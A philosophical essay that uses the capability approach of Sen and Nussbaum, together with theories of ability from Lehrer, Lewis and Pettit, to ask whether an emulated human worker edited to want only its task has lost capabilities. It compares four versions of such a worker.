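# The capability approach and emulated workers edited to want only their work

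## The capability approach and the case of the edited worker

Suppose a company makes a working computer copy of an adult human's brain, then edits the copy so that it processes invoices with joy and wants nothing else. The copy never tires of invoices or misses its old friends. When asked how it is doing, it gives a cheerful and sincere answer. If we judge a life by how satisfied the person living it feels, the copy is doing about as well as anyone ever has.

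The capability approach uses a different measure, which is what people are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed it from 1979 onwards, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of justice on it. By that measure, the edited copy may have lost nearly everything its human original could do. Or it may have lost only the wish to do those things, in which case people can reasonably disagree about whether it has lost any capability. Sen wrote about human beings, and Nussbaum wrote about human beings and other animals. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of an edited copy of a person using the capability approach, so readers have to infer what Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas imply for one, and those who accept all of these ideas may still reach different conclusions.

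### Brain emulation

Such a copy is called an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which need only produce the same outputs as the original. An emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. An edited worker is an emulation of an adult that someone has altered to do one task happily and want nothing else. The distinction matters because this worker starts out with the original's memories, skills and attachments, which the editor then has to work on.

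No one is close to building an emulated worker. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, less than a ten-thousandth of one percent of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system appeared in September 2026, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. After hobbyists connected the map to video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong they are, how long a signal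 takes to cross them or how each cell behaves electrically. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness aside, and Mineault denies that the virtual flies are conscious. But the case of the edited worker must assume that the worker is conscious and feels its joy. Otherwise there would be nobody whose life could go well or badly. Readers who doubt that a computer could ever be conscious can read everything about the worker as a description of what would be true if it were.

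### Functionings and capabilities

Sen developed his measure by criticizing the two that economists mostly used, what people own and how pleased they are. Sen (1985) argues against the first in *The Standard of Living* by describing two poor people, A and B. A has more money and eats more than B, but is worse nourished because of a fast metabolism and a parasite. It would be odd to say that A has the higher standard of living. Money and food matter for the life they make possible, and the same goods do more for some people than for others.

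Sen calls the pieces of that life functionings, which are things a person actually does or is, such as being healthy, playing or having friends. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses. *The capability approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) describes functionings as capabilities that people have realised. (This differs from the engineering sense of "capability", which means what an AI system can do.) The word "real" excludes opportunities that exist only on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because her nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way of getting there.

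Functionings need not be strenuous or impressive. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) counts lying peacefully in the grass as one. Feeling happy is another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, so the approach has a place for the worker's joy. Processing invoices is also a functioning, so the worker has at least these two in abundance.

A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to them, from which they choose one to live. The set has to contain combinations because choosing one option can rule out another. A mother might be able to work the night shift or put her children to bed, but not both on the same evening, so listing the two options separately would overstate her freedom.

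Sen's best-known example, which Nussbaum also uses, concerns two equally undernourished people, one fasting and the other starving. Their functionings are the same with respect to nutrition, but only the person who is fasting could eat instead. Considering nutrition alone, that person's capability set is {well nourished, undernourished}, while the starving person's is {undernourished}. An observer who recorded only their functionings would miss this difference.

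The worker goes without friends, music and rest, and does not mind. It may be like a fasting person, who could eat but chooses not to, or like a starving person, depending on exactly what the editor changed.

### Why satisfaction is not the measure

Sen objects to judging well-being by satisfaction mainly because people come to want less when they can get less. *The Standard of Living* describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught to be content. Sen does not believe that this man is doing well just because he feels fine. Counting fulfilled desires works no better, since people who have given up hope stop wanting what they do not expect to get. A slave may have few desires left and see most of them met. Nussbaum also distrusts existing preferences, and her example is schooling for children with severe cognitive disabilities.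 Many of them could probably be satisfied without it, but a society that withheld it would fail to treat them with the dignity they have. Neither author dismisses happiness. Sen thinks it is clearly valuable and objects only to treating it as the one thing that counts.

Desires that have shrunk to fit bad circumstances are called adaptive preferences. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns sets out several accounts of them. Jon Elster's model is the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Serene Khader's definition is stricter and has three conditions: the preference conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and the person would probably not have formed it in better ones. The edited worker's preference seems clearly to meet the third condition, because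 hardly any adult left alone would come to want only invoices. Much of the dispute is about whether it meets the first.

Robeyns also warns that outsiders looking for adaptive preferences can easily mistake a sensible trade-off for a deformed desire, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. She cites David Clark's finding that the evidence for widespread adaptation is limited. The difficulty of identifying adaptive preferences mostly disappears with the edited worker, because an engineer gave it its wants and presumably kept a record of the changes.

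Applying Sen's argument directly to the worker raises a more serious difficulty. In Sen's cases, people lose opportunities and then stop wanting them, whereas an editor can remove the worker's desires and leave its opportunities intact. Sen also attributes the missing desires of the downtrodden to lost hope and fear of disappointment, and contrasts them with what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection". But the worker has no fears, and some versions of it could reflect for a hundred years without wanting time off. Sen's argument therefore defeats the claim that the worker's joy is enough to show that it is well off. Showing that the worker is badly off would take a further argument.

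### Nussbaum's three levels of capability

Nussbaum divides capabilities according to where they come from, and this division helps describe what an editor might do to a mind. A girl who grows up to criticise her government in public is born with the equipment for language and thought. Nussbaum calls this a basic capability, the material from which trained abilities develop. Her family and school turn it into a developed ability to think critically and speak to a crowd, which is an internal capability. If she also lives somewhere she can hold a meeting without going to prison, she has a combined capability, which is the developed ability together with outside conditions that let her use it.

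A person can have an internal capability without the combined one. Nussbaum writes that many countries educate people well enough to speak on politics and then punish them for doing so. Other societies get something right by allowing political speech, but their schools are so bad that a poor citizen who never learned to read or argue has neither capability. Nussbaum admits that the line between the two levels is blurred, since people usually acquire an internal capability by exercising it and can lose it when they have no chance to. A human clerk who spoke to no one for thirty years would probably speak worse afterward. Whether an emulation would decline in the same way would depend on how its engineers had built it.

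Sen and Nussbaum use "basic capability" differently. Sen means the freedom to do certain elementary things that people need to survive and escape poverty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nussbaum means inborn equipment, which is the relevant sense for a mind that someone has edited.

### The ten headings and the threshold

Many human capabilities do not matter to justice, such as Nussbaum's example of being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. To identify those that do, she asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she arrives at ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; and control over one's environment. She describes each in a paragraph and presents the list as a proposal that others may contest.

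Nussbaum sets a threshold for each of the ten capabilities, the minimum level that justice requires for everyone. She wants it to be ample without being utopian, and she leaves the exact level to each nation's constitution, courts and legislature. A surplus in one capability does not make up for a shortfall in another. If a government takes away its citizens' religious freedom, they have a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in everything else, and paying them would not meet that claim. By the same reasoning, a large amount of enjoyable work could not make up for a shortfall in other capabilities.

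The threshold is a minimum level of combined capability. Adults above it may leave any of their opportunities unused, and Nussbaum opposes governments that try to make people lead healthy or worthwhile lives. This respect for choice is harder to apply to someone whose dislikes came from an engineer than to a person who stays at home because they dislike parties. Both a defender and a critic of the worker's condition could appeal to respect for choice.

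### How well a life goes, and what a person is owed

Sen mainly uses the capability approach to compare how well people's lives are going, while Nussbaum mainly uses it to say what a just society owes them.

Sen's comparisons begin with what he calls dominance. If one life has more of some valuable thing than another and no less of any, it is the better life in that respect, regardless of how much each thing is worth. The method is sound and often useful, for instance in comparing the very rich with the very poor, but it cannot rank two lives when each has more of something valuable than the other. If the edit made the worker happier but also took away something valuable, dominance could not rank the worker's life against the original's.

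To get further, someone has to weigh the worker's joy against the rest. Sen accepts ranges of weights instead of exact ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth of a unit of health. If that weight is *w*, one unit of literacy and two of health score *w* + 2, while two of literacy and one of health score 2*w* + 1. The first total is larger whenever *w* is below 1, so all four agree on the ranking without settling their disagreement. People could agree about the worker in the same way only if every reasonable weight on joy gave the same ranking. People who study happiness professionally disagree about its weight by much more than a factor of two or three.

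Two other remarks of Sen's bear on how well the worker's life goes. First, he distinguishes a person's success in reaching her own goals, or agency achievement, from her well-being. Someone who gives her life for a cause may succeed completely as an agent while doing herself terrible harm. The worker has one goal and reaches it all day, which is agency achievement whether or not it adds to the worker's well-being. Second, in *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) writes of the capability to lead lives that people value "and have reason to value". The worker values only its task. Sen's last five words allow that it may have reason to value other things as well, but they are not an argument that it does.

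Nussbaum has the narrower aim of specifying what a decent society must secure for each person. She declines to give a complete account of what makes a life good because she holds that a state should be fair to citizens with different religious and secular ideas of how to live, a position philosophers call political liberalism.

If the worker fell below one of Nussbaum's ten thresholds, it would follow that someone owes the worker something and has not provided it, but not that the worker's life is going badly. A contented citizen whom the law bars from voting has a complaint of justice even if voting would not make her happier and she has no wish to complain. A person could also be above all ten thresholds and still waste her life, by her own standards or anyone else's.

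Others who use the capability approach need not share Nussbaum's restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the approach as a general framework for many particular theories, which share the view that well-being consists in functionings and capabilities. A philosopher could build a theory of welfare on that view and use it to assess how well the worker is doing. The philosopher would have to justify the weights given to different functionings and capabilities, and the list Nussbaum drew up for constitutions would not justify them.

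### Four versions of the worker

"Edited to want nothing else" could describe several quite different edits, which affect different parts of a capability. Four versions cover the main differences.

| Version | Wants | Abilities | Outside opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent worker | Only its task, though experience or reflection could lead it to want more | Keeps its other abilities | Has time, company and a place to use them |
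| Fixed worker | Only its task, and nothing can lead it to want more | Keeps its other abilities | Has time, company and a place to use them |
| Stripped worker | Only its task | Has lost its other abilities, which the editor deleted along with the wants | Has time, company and a place, and no abilities to use there |
| Confined worker | Only its task; it may or may not be able to come to want more | Keeps its other abilities | Has no time, company or place to use them |

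Suppose the human original sang in a choir and phoned her brother on Sundays, and the company offers its workers a free Sunday. The indifferent worker would rather do invoices, but if somebody persuaded it to sit in on a rehearsal, it might start humming along, and a month later it might ask for another free Sunday. The fixed worker can still sing the alto part perfectly and describe her brother, and it will do both on request, but no number of rehearsals will make it want another. The free day is of no use to the stripped worker because it cannot hold a tune or follow a conversation about the family. The confined worker could still sing if it had time, but it never gets the offer and goes from one invoice to the next without a break or anyone else to listen to.

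In Nussbaum's terms, the editor of the stripped worker has removed internal capabilities, while the owner of the confined worker has withheld the external conditions needed for combined capabilities. An owner could do both to the same worker. Both kinds of deprivation have close human parallels. Illness and injury take away abilities, and Nussbaum compares blocking the use of a developed ability to imprisonment.

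The indifferent and fixed workers are stranger cases, because they have the ability and the opportunity to do other things and lack only the desire. A person who has never cared for opera resembles the indifferent worker, at least in that one taste. It is harder to find a human counterpart to the fixed worker, who could do many things but cannot come to want any of them. The definition of a capability depends on the words "if one chooses", and Sen and Nussbaum were presumably thinking of people who could at least come to want what they were free to choose.

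## Whether a person still has an option after the wish for it is removed

Suppose the company gives the edited worker a free Sunday, and a choir has a place for an alto. Nobody would stop the worker from going, but it would certainly stay with its invoices. Whether it has the option of singing depends on how we read the "if" in the definition of a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "if" when it defines a real freedom as having all the means one needs to do something if one wishes to.

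The capability approach leaves what to want up to the person. This is sensible when people's wishes are their own, but it is less clear what to say about someone whose wishes an engineer has removed.

### What the worker would do if it chose

Philosophers who study ability in general have long argued about the same "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which its authors revised in April 2025, the most prominent theory of this kind is the conditional analysis. Its simplest form is one sentence:

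*S* can do *A* if and only if *S* would do *A* if *S* chose to.

(The entry uses "tried" where this version uses "chose", but according to it the difference doesn't matter.) In 1748, David Hume similarly described liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what we will. He thought anyone who was not "a prisoner and in chains" had it.

Under the conditional analysis, the fixed worker can sing in the choir on Sunday if it would do so were it to choose to, with everything else kept as close as possible to the way things are. It has the voice, it remembers the alto part and the hall is open, so it would sing. It can therefore sing, and for the same reason it can phone its brother or read a novel. The stripped worker and the confined worker cannot sing in the choir. The stripped worker would turn up but be unable to sing, and the confined worker has no Sunday on which to go.

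But the analysis gives the same result for the indifferent worker and the fixed worker, because it doesn't depend on whether *S* could ever come to choose *A*. On this analysis, an editor could permanently fix a person's wants without removing any of their abilities.

The analysis applies only to actions, but functionings also include states. In the encyclopedia's account, speaking French is an ability but understanding it is not, because understanding a sentence is not usually something one does. The worker could phone its brother by choosing to, but it could not miss him by choosing to, and an editor who removed the wish for his company removed most of what missing him consists of. Singing is an action, so it is an easy case for the view that the fixed worker has lost nothing.

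### Lehrer's red sweets

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man who is offered a bowl of sweets, some of them small red sugar balls. The man has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he does not take one. His arm works and the bowl is within reach, so he would have taken one if he had chosen to. But he cannot bring himself to choose one, and so he is, in Lehrer's words, "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional analysis must therefore be wrong, because it implies that he is able to take one.

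Lehrer's objection does not depend on any view of free will. This matters because emulations also raise a much broader doubt. An emulation on an ordinary computer will always behave the same way given the same state and input, and some philosophers hold that nobody in a deterministic world can do anything except what they actually do. Helen Steward, for example, thinks that to act is to exercise a power that the agent could have left unexercised, even with everything beforehand exactly the same. By that standard, an unedited emulation would have no options either, and neither would humans if physics is deterministic, so the standard cannot be used to identify what the edit took away. Lehrer's example helps with this because most people are able to take a red sweet.

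Unlike Lehrer's man, who recoils from the sweets and could not take one even to please his host, the fixed worker will sing if somebody asks, presumably because it treats a request as part of the job. It can therefore form the intention to sing, but it cannot put an invoice aside to sing just because it would like to. If Lehrer is right, the worker can still sing on request but has lost the option of spending its Sunday singing for its own reasons, which is the option that matters to a capability theorist.

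Being unable to choose something is not always a misfortune. Most people could not bring themselves to drown the family dog, though they are physically able to, and nobody thinks of them as deprived. So even a reader who accepts that the fixed worker cannot choose to sing has to explain why this inability is more like a phobia than like the dog owner's decency. Part of the answer may be that the dog owner has reasons she would stand by, while the worker has no reason against singing.

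### Replies to Lehrer

One reply distinguishes two kinds of ability. Lehrer's man has the non-psychological ability to take a sweet but lacks the psychological one, and the conditional analysis covers only the non-psychological kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that our ordinary notion of ability seems to involve both. For the fixed worker, the distinction leaves open which kind of ability a capability requires.

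Donald Davidson traced the problem to the word "try", because trying is itself something a person may be unable to do. He proposed replacing it with desires and beliefs, so that a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. But this version still implies that Lehrer's man can eat a red sweet, even though he cannot have the desire for one. The fixed worker is a purer example of the same problem, because its condition consists entirely of an inability to acquire desires.

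Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan say that a person can do *A* only if some action is "practically available" to her such that, if she tries to do it, she does *A*. This seems to give the right answer about the sweets, if choosing one is not practically available to Lehrer's man. But they do not explain in more basic terms what makes an action available, so someone unsure whether the fixed worker could choose to sing will be just as unsure whether choosing to sing is available to it.

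Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it, and so is a glass that would turn to steel just before the blow. These philosophers reason that if simple conditionals fail for glasses too, their failure for people may not show anything special about ability. They propose that a person can do *A* if she has the disposition to do *A* when she tries to. By this standard the fixed worker can plainly sing, just as a glass locked in a vault, where nothing will ever strike it, is still fragile.

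Whether the worker can still sing may depend on how the editor fixed its wants. Suppose the worker can form new wishes, but the editor has installed a program that erases each one as soon as the worker starts to act on it. It is then false that the worker would sing if it chose to, so by the simple analysis it cannot sing. On the dispositional view it can, just as the glass that would turn to steel when struck is still fragile. Yet an observer who watched the worker process invoices for a century could not tell whether it had such a program or locked wants. It would be strange if the owner could restore the worker's ability to sing by replacing the program with locked wants.

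Critics doubt that the dispositional view answers Lehrer. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that it inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Randolph Clarke objects that if something would stop a person from doing *A*, and she has no say over it, then it is not up to her whether she uses her capacity to do *A*. He had in mind obstacles that would make an attempt fail, but his objection seems at least as strong when the obstacle keeps the person from trying, and the fixed worker has no say over its edit.

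Defenders of the dispositional view can reply that they mean general ability. A trained tennis player without a racket has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability, which she would have if she were on a court with everything she needed. Similarly, the fixed worker would have the general ability to sing, whether or not it could sing on Sunday. This reply may save the theory, but it does little to show that the worker has kept its capabilities. The confined worker also has the general ability to sing, and a capability is a real opportunity, which is much closer to specific ability.

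Romy Jaster counts a person as able to do something if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to do it. On this view, a good golfer who misses an easy putt was still able to make it, and the fixed worker is able to sing, since it sings well whenever someone asks. On another view, which goes back to David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, the truth of "she can" depends on which facts the speaker is holding fixed. If a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, she can ride a bicycle given her skills, but not given the theft. The fixed worker can sing if we hold only its voice and memory fixed, but cannot spend Sunday singing for pleasure if we hold its wants fixed as well. This explains why people disagree about the worker, but not which facts a capability theorist should hold fixed. It also seems odd, according to the encyclopedia, that what a person is able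 to do should depend on the interests of people talking about her.

In an account published after his death, Lewis proposed that a person can do something if there is a basic action that would amount to doing it and no obstacle to her performing that action. He only began to develop a theory of obstacles. His account fits the capability approach well, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes capabilities as freedoms cleared of potential obstacles. On Lewis's account, the disagreement over the fixed worker is only about whether being unable to want something is an obstacle to doing it.

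The 2025 revision of the entry on abilities leaves the dispute open. It accepts the objection to the simple conditional analysis, but holds that the link between ability and the will is too persistent an idea to drop. It describes work on better versions as lively, and suggests that the analysis of ability may still be in its early stages. A verdict on the fixed worker therefore has to depend on what capabilities are for.

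### Obstacles inside the person

Sen has always allowed for obstacles inside the person. His "conversion factors", which determine how much someone can do with a resource, include personal traits as well as circumstances. A bicycle gives a lot of mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child, but very little to someone who never learned or whose legs do not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists metabolism, physical condition, sex, reading skills and intelligence as personal conversion factors, but does not list desires.

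If not wanting something counted as an obstacle to it, a fasting person would lack the capability to eat, just as a starving person does. Sen's distinction between fasting and starving would disappear, and every option that people decline would drop out of their capability sets. Lacking a wish therefore cannot by itself remove a capability, and a worker edited to be indifferent to singing in a choir on Sundays still has that option.

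This argument does not cover someone who cannot come to want a thing. The person fasting for religious reasons could break the fast tomorrow. But a person with severe anorexia may sit in front of a meal, know that she needs it and be unable to bring herself to eat, even though she would swallow the food if she chose to. Few people would put the two in the same category, and doctors who treat her try to give her back an option she has lost. If that is the right way to see her, an inability to choose can take away a capability even when food is available.

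Nussbaum's examples support the same conclusion. She describes Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, whose internal capabilities she takes to include skill in sewing, the political skill she has learned, her new self-confidence and her freedom from an earlier fear. A woman who is too frightened to speak at a public meeting may know exactly what she would say, and might say it well if she chose to speak. On the simple conditional analysis, she would then have the ability to speak, but Nussbaum seems to think she lacks something until the fear is gone.

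Fear usually keeps a person from something she wants, or would want if she dared to think about it. The fixed worker has no such wish for fear to block. So Nussbaum's examples show that a state of mind can reduce a person's capabilities, but not that lacking a wish does.

Nussbaum has described an internal capability as a state of the person that is sufficient for exercising a function, so far as the person herself is concerned. Read strictly, this would mean that anyone who does not feel like singing lacks the internal capability to sing, because something about her is keeping her from it. Nussbaum cannot mean that, since she often defends people who decline their opportunities. She must mean that the state is sufficient apart from the decision to exercise the function. Her definition therefore leaves open whether the power to decide differently is part of the internal capability, and readers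 have to look elsewhere in her work for an answer.

Nussbaum's discussion of people with severe cognitive disabilities is the best evidence that internal capability includes a capacity for choice, which a person can lack. Some of these people cannot develop enough of that capacity to exercise an opportunity on their own, and she proposes that a surrogate might do it for them, for example by voting on their behalf. She writes that in such cases the surrogate may supply part of the internal capability. The fixed worker differs in that it can reason about voting as well as anyone. But if it cannot decide in favour of anything except invoices, it seems to lack the same capacity for choice.

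### Getting what one prefers, whatever it is

In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) gives a more precise reading of Sen. On this reading, a capability is a kind of freedom in which a person's preference decides what happens, even if she does not make the choice herself. In Sen's example, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know she would refuse it, even though they think she is less likely to recover without it.

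On Pettit's reading, a person's preference has to be decisive whatever its content. A person who gets *A* because she prefers *A*, but would not have got *B* if she had preferred *B*, is not free to choose between them. The main argument for this condition, which comes from Isaiah Berlin, is that without it a prisoner could set himself free by learning to want to be in prison.

Berlin's argument applies to the confined worker. The worker wants invoices and gets them, but it would get them whatever it wanted. Editing its desires has made it content but has not made it free. If contentment were enough for freedom, an owner could free a whole workforce while keeping it confined.

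The fixed worker seems to pass the same test, since it would get to sing if it preferred to. But Pettit assumes that the choice a person would make in such an imagined case must express how she is disposed now, because otherwise respecting that choice gives no power to her as she is. The unconscious patient is disposed to refuse the treatment even while unconscious, and the indifferent worker is already disposed to want a second free Sunday after enough rehearsals. Nothing in the fixed worker disposes it to prefer singing under any circumstances, and a worker that did prefer singing would have had a different edit. A promise that this other worker could sing does not seem to empower the fixed worker. However, Pettit was explaining how other people can act on someone's preference, not discussing altered minds, so a defender of the fixed worker's capabilities could refuse to extend his assumption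 to this case.

Pettit adds that a person's preference must be decisive without depending on anyone's favour, a condition he admits Sen does not explicitly state. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to offer his poor subjects food, excellent teachers and flights to foreign hospitals, which they are free to accept or refuse. Pettit thinks that their prospects are good but that they lack the corresponding capabilities, because the ruler could stop whenever he liked. A worker whose free Sundays depend on the company's goodwill is in the same position, and the company can also edit it again. By this standard, even the indifferent worker lacks the capability to sing in the choir until someone protects its free time and its mind from its owner. Dependence on favour comes in degrees, so a contract or a regulator could improve the worker's position without making it perfectly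 secure.

### The workaholic and the willing servant

Nussbaum does not want her list of capabilities used to condemn people who work all the time. Someone may prefer to work so intensely that she leaves no room for play, but if she has real opportunities to play, she has the capability and has chosen not to use it. Nussbaum contrasts her with people who cannot play because the law sets no decent limit on their working hours, and with women who do a day's paid work and then a second day's work at home.

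The confined worker is plainly in the position of those women. The indifferent worker resembles the workaholic. The fixed worker would spend a free Sunday working, as both of them would, but no experience could make the fixed worker want to work less, whereas a heart attack or the birth of a grandchild can change what a workaholic wants. Some human workaholics may never change, and from the outside they would look exactly like the fixed worker, but they could have changed if their lives had gone differently.

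In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales makes the question harder to settle by imagining AI systems that matter morally, are about as intelligent as people, enjoy serving humans and have no desires unrelated to serving. He stipulates that nobody coerces them and that they "could leave at any point", although they never will. Unlike edited workers, they have had these desires since they came into existence, so nobody replaced earlier ones.

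Later in the paper, Bales calls the same servants psychologically incapable of shedding their desire to serve. He uses Alfred Mele's idea that a designer compels someone to have a desire by implanting one that the person is practically unable to get rid of. So the servant could leave, but it cannot stop wanting to stay. These claims are consistent if "could leave" means that nothing external blocks the servant and that it would succeed in leaving if it chose to, which is the sense captured by the conditional analysis. They are much harder to reconcile if "could leave" means that the servant might really choose to leave.

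Bales argues that the servants' desire to serve runs deep and that they have no contrary desires that would start a change, so in practice they will never give it up. He moves rather quickly from this to the claim that they cannot give it up. The indifferent worker also has no contrary desires on its first day, but a month of rehearsals might give it some. Showing that a worker cannot change also requires assuming that no experience could produce a contrary desire. This is true of the fixed worker by definition, but it may or may not be true of Bales's servants.

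He himself concludes that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy, and he does not discuss capabilities. But a person may lose autonomy without losing any capabilities, as another of Mele's stories suggests. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is not industrious until the dean hypnotises her and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. Many people judge that Beth's autonomy has suffered and Ann's has not. Yet the two women may now have the same capability set, since a capability is an opportunity a person has now, however she came to be who she is. An editor may therefore have violated a worker's autonomy even if the worker kept every capability it had.

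### Abilities that fade

Even if the fixed worker begins with all its abilities, it may not keep them. The decay that Nussbaum mentions comes from a lack of opportunity, whereas this worker has the opportunity and never takes it, but the effect on a singing voice is much the same. Several philosophers hold that the need for practice distinguishes skills from other abilities. After ten years of processing invoices, a worker with a humanlike memory might remember that the choir had an alto part but be unable to sing it, like a retired ski instructor who still knows how to ski, and could teach it, but can no longer ski down a slope. With respect to singing, the fixed worker would have become a stripped worker without further editing.

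The indifferent worker's voice may fade too, but it can practise if it comes to want to sing. The fixed worker could also practise if it chose to, but this again depends on its choosing to.

The worker's engineers could prevent this by stopping the relevant parts of the emulation from changing, or by restoring them from a backup every week. Whether the fixed worker can still sing after ten years may then depend on whether its owner will pay for the maintenance, and an owner who bought the worker to handle invoices has no obvious reason to do so.

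### An undo command

Suppose the company keeps a copy of the person from before the edit and gives the worker a command that restores that person's wants and abilities. The company's lawyers could argue that the worker has lost nothing, because it can have its old life back whenever it likes.

On the conditional analysis, there is a case that the worker still has the option to sing. If it chose to give the command that restores its wants, it could then choose to sing. The argument also works for the stripped worker, because the command would restore its abilities too. But being able to do something is different from being able to gain that ability. A person who cannot swim may be able to take lessons, but this will not help her if she falls into a river today. Similarly, the command gives the stripped worker a way to regain the ability to sing, provided that it might actually use the command.

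The fixed worker will never knowingly use the command to change its wants. The only reason to do so would be to want other things or to have the life that went with them, and the worker cannot come to want either. Lehrer's man could take a pill to cure his aversion to red sweets, as long as he had no aversion to the pill, but the fixed worker cannot want its cure. It might give the command if someone told it that this would speed up the invoices, but then it would have been tricked into the change. The command therefore gives the fixed worker one more option that it cannot want to take, and the dispute is about whether it has such options at all.

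It is also unclear whose option it would be. If the company started the saved copy on another machine, the copy would have a life to lead, but the worker would still be processing invoices. Restoring the worker in place is a harder case, because the resulting person might not be the worker. Bales suggests that an AI without the servant's desires would have such a different psychology that it would presumably be a different system. If the same is true of the worker, the command would replace the worker.

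The command would do more good if somebody else could use it. Pettit allows that people can make someone's preference decisive by following her past instructions. Suppose the original had left instructions before the edit to restore her after five years, and a trustee independent of the company carried them out. Her preference from before the edit would then control what happened, much as the unconscious patient's earlier preference does. But the patient has no present wish that conflicts with her earlier one, whereas the worker would want the trustee to let it keep working on the invoices.

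### Verdicts on the four workers

The table shows whether, under each account, the worker can spend a free Sunday singing in the choir for its own reasons. It assumes that the fixed worker's wants are locked, its voice has not yet faded, and nobody has provided an undo command.

| Account | Indifferent worker | Fixed worker | Stripped worker | Confined worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis | Can | Can | Cannot | Cannot |
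| Dispositional accounts | Can | Can (disputed) | Cannot | Has the general ability, but no opportunity |
| Accounts that also require being able to choose it | Can | Cannot (disputed) | Cannot | Cannot |
| Lewis's account of obstacles | Can | Depends on whether locked wants are an obstacle | Cannot | Cannot |
| Accounts on which "can" depends on context | Can, unless we hold its present wants fixed | Can if we hold only its skills fixed; cannot if we also hold its wants fixed | Cannot | Can if we ignore its schedule; otherwise cannot |
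| Pettit's reading of capability | Can, if its Sundays do not depend on the company's favour | Disputed | Cannot | Cannot |

There is no real disagreement about the stripped worker or the confined worker. A person who hates opera and is content to stay away still has the capability to go, so the fact that the indifferent worker does not yet have any motive to sing does not show that it cannot choose to sing this Sunday.

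The serious dispute is over the fixed worker. Nussbaum describes a capability as an "opportunity to select", which favours the stricter verdict that this worker does not have the option of singing. The worker is able to sing and is free to go, but it cannot select singing over invoices, just as Lehrer's man cannot select a red sweet. The stricter verdict makes things harder for capability theorists, who would have to find out what a person could come to want before they could say what she is able to do. They could check the fixed worker's edit log, but no such record exists for a human who has never shown any interest in singing.

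## What an option is worth to someone who will never take it

Suppose for the sake of argument that the fixed worker still has the option of singing on its free Sunday. The company then cancels free Sundays. The worker processes invoices just as joyfully as it would have anyway, and never notices the change. Anyone who thinks the worker is now worse off has to explain how.

### The objection from unused options

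The case for saying that the worker has lost nothing has two premises:

1. An option matters to a person only if she will use it or wants to have it.
2. The worker will never use its other options or want to have them.

If both are true, the worker loses nothing when those options are closed. The words "wants to have it" cover people who value options they never expect to use, such as someone who has no plans to leave her country but would hate to lose her passport. The fixed worker does not value its other options even in this way.

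The second premise is true of the fixed worker by definition, but it may be false of the indifferent worker, which might have loved singing after a month of rehearsals. Cancelling its Sundays would then deprive it of something that even the objector would recognise as a loss. The owner might reply that this worker will never want to sing because it will never hear a choir, but it will never hear one only because the owner confines it. The owner can't use that result to justify the confinement, so the second premise has to be true of a worker whose options stay open.

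The first premise is close to textbook economics. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, explains that standard consumer theory values all the bundles a shopper could afford by the one she buys. If the other bundles became unavailable, the theory would treat her as just as well off. Sen thinks this leaves something out. He describes a disabled man who has come to terms with being unable to move about freely, and whose contentment hides what he lacks. The example is persuasive partly because the man might well move about if he could. The fixed worker would not use its missing options, so we can't tell from the example whether it has lost anything.

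### Berlin's contented slave

Isaiah Berlin's argument about the prisoner also applies to a slave. If a slave is free whenever he can do everything he wants, his master can free him by removing his desires. Berlin concluded that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to him, whether or not he wants to go through them. According to *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella 2023), most philosophers who write about freedom agree that people do not become freer by adapting their desires to their constraints. A few disagree, citing the Stoics and Buddhists who try to rid themselves of desire.

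The objector can accept Berlin's argument about the amount of freedom, agree that the worker becomes less free when the company cancels its Sundays, and still deny that the lost freedom was worth anything to the worker. Sen separates how much freedom a person has from how much it contributes to her well-being. He calls it a non sequitur to infer that her freedom is unchanged because her choice is unchanged, but allows that someone might still argue that the lost options do not affect her real interests.

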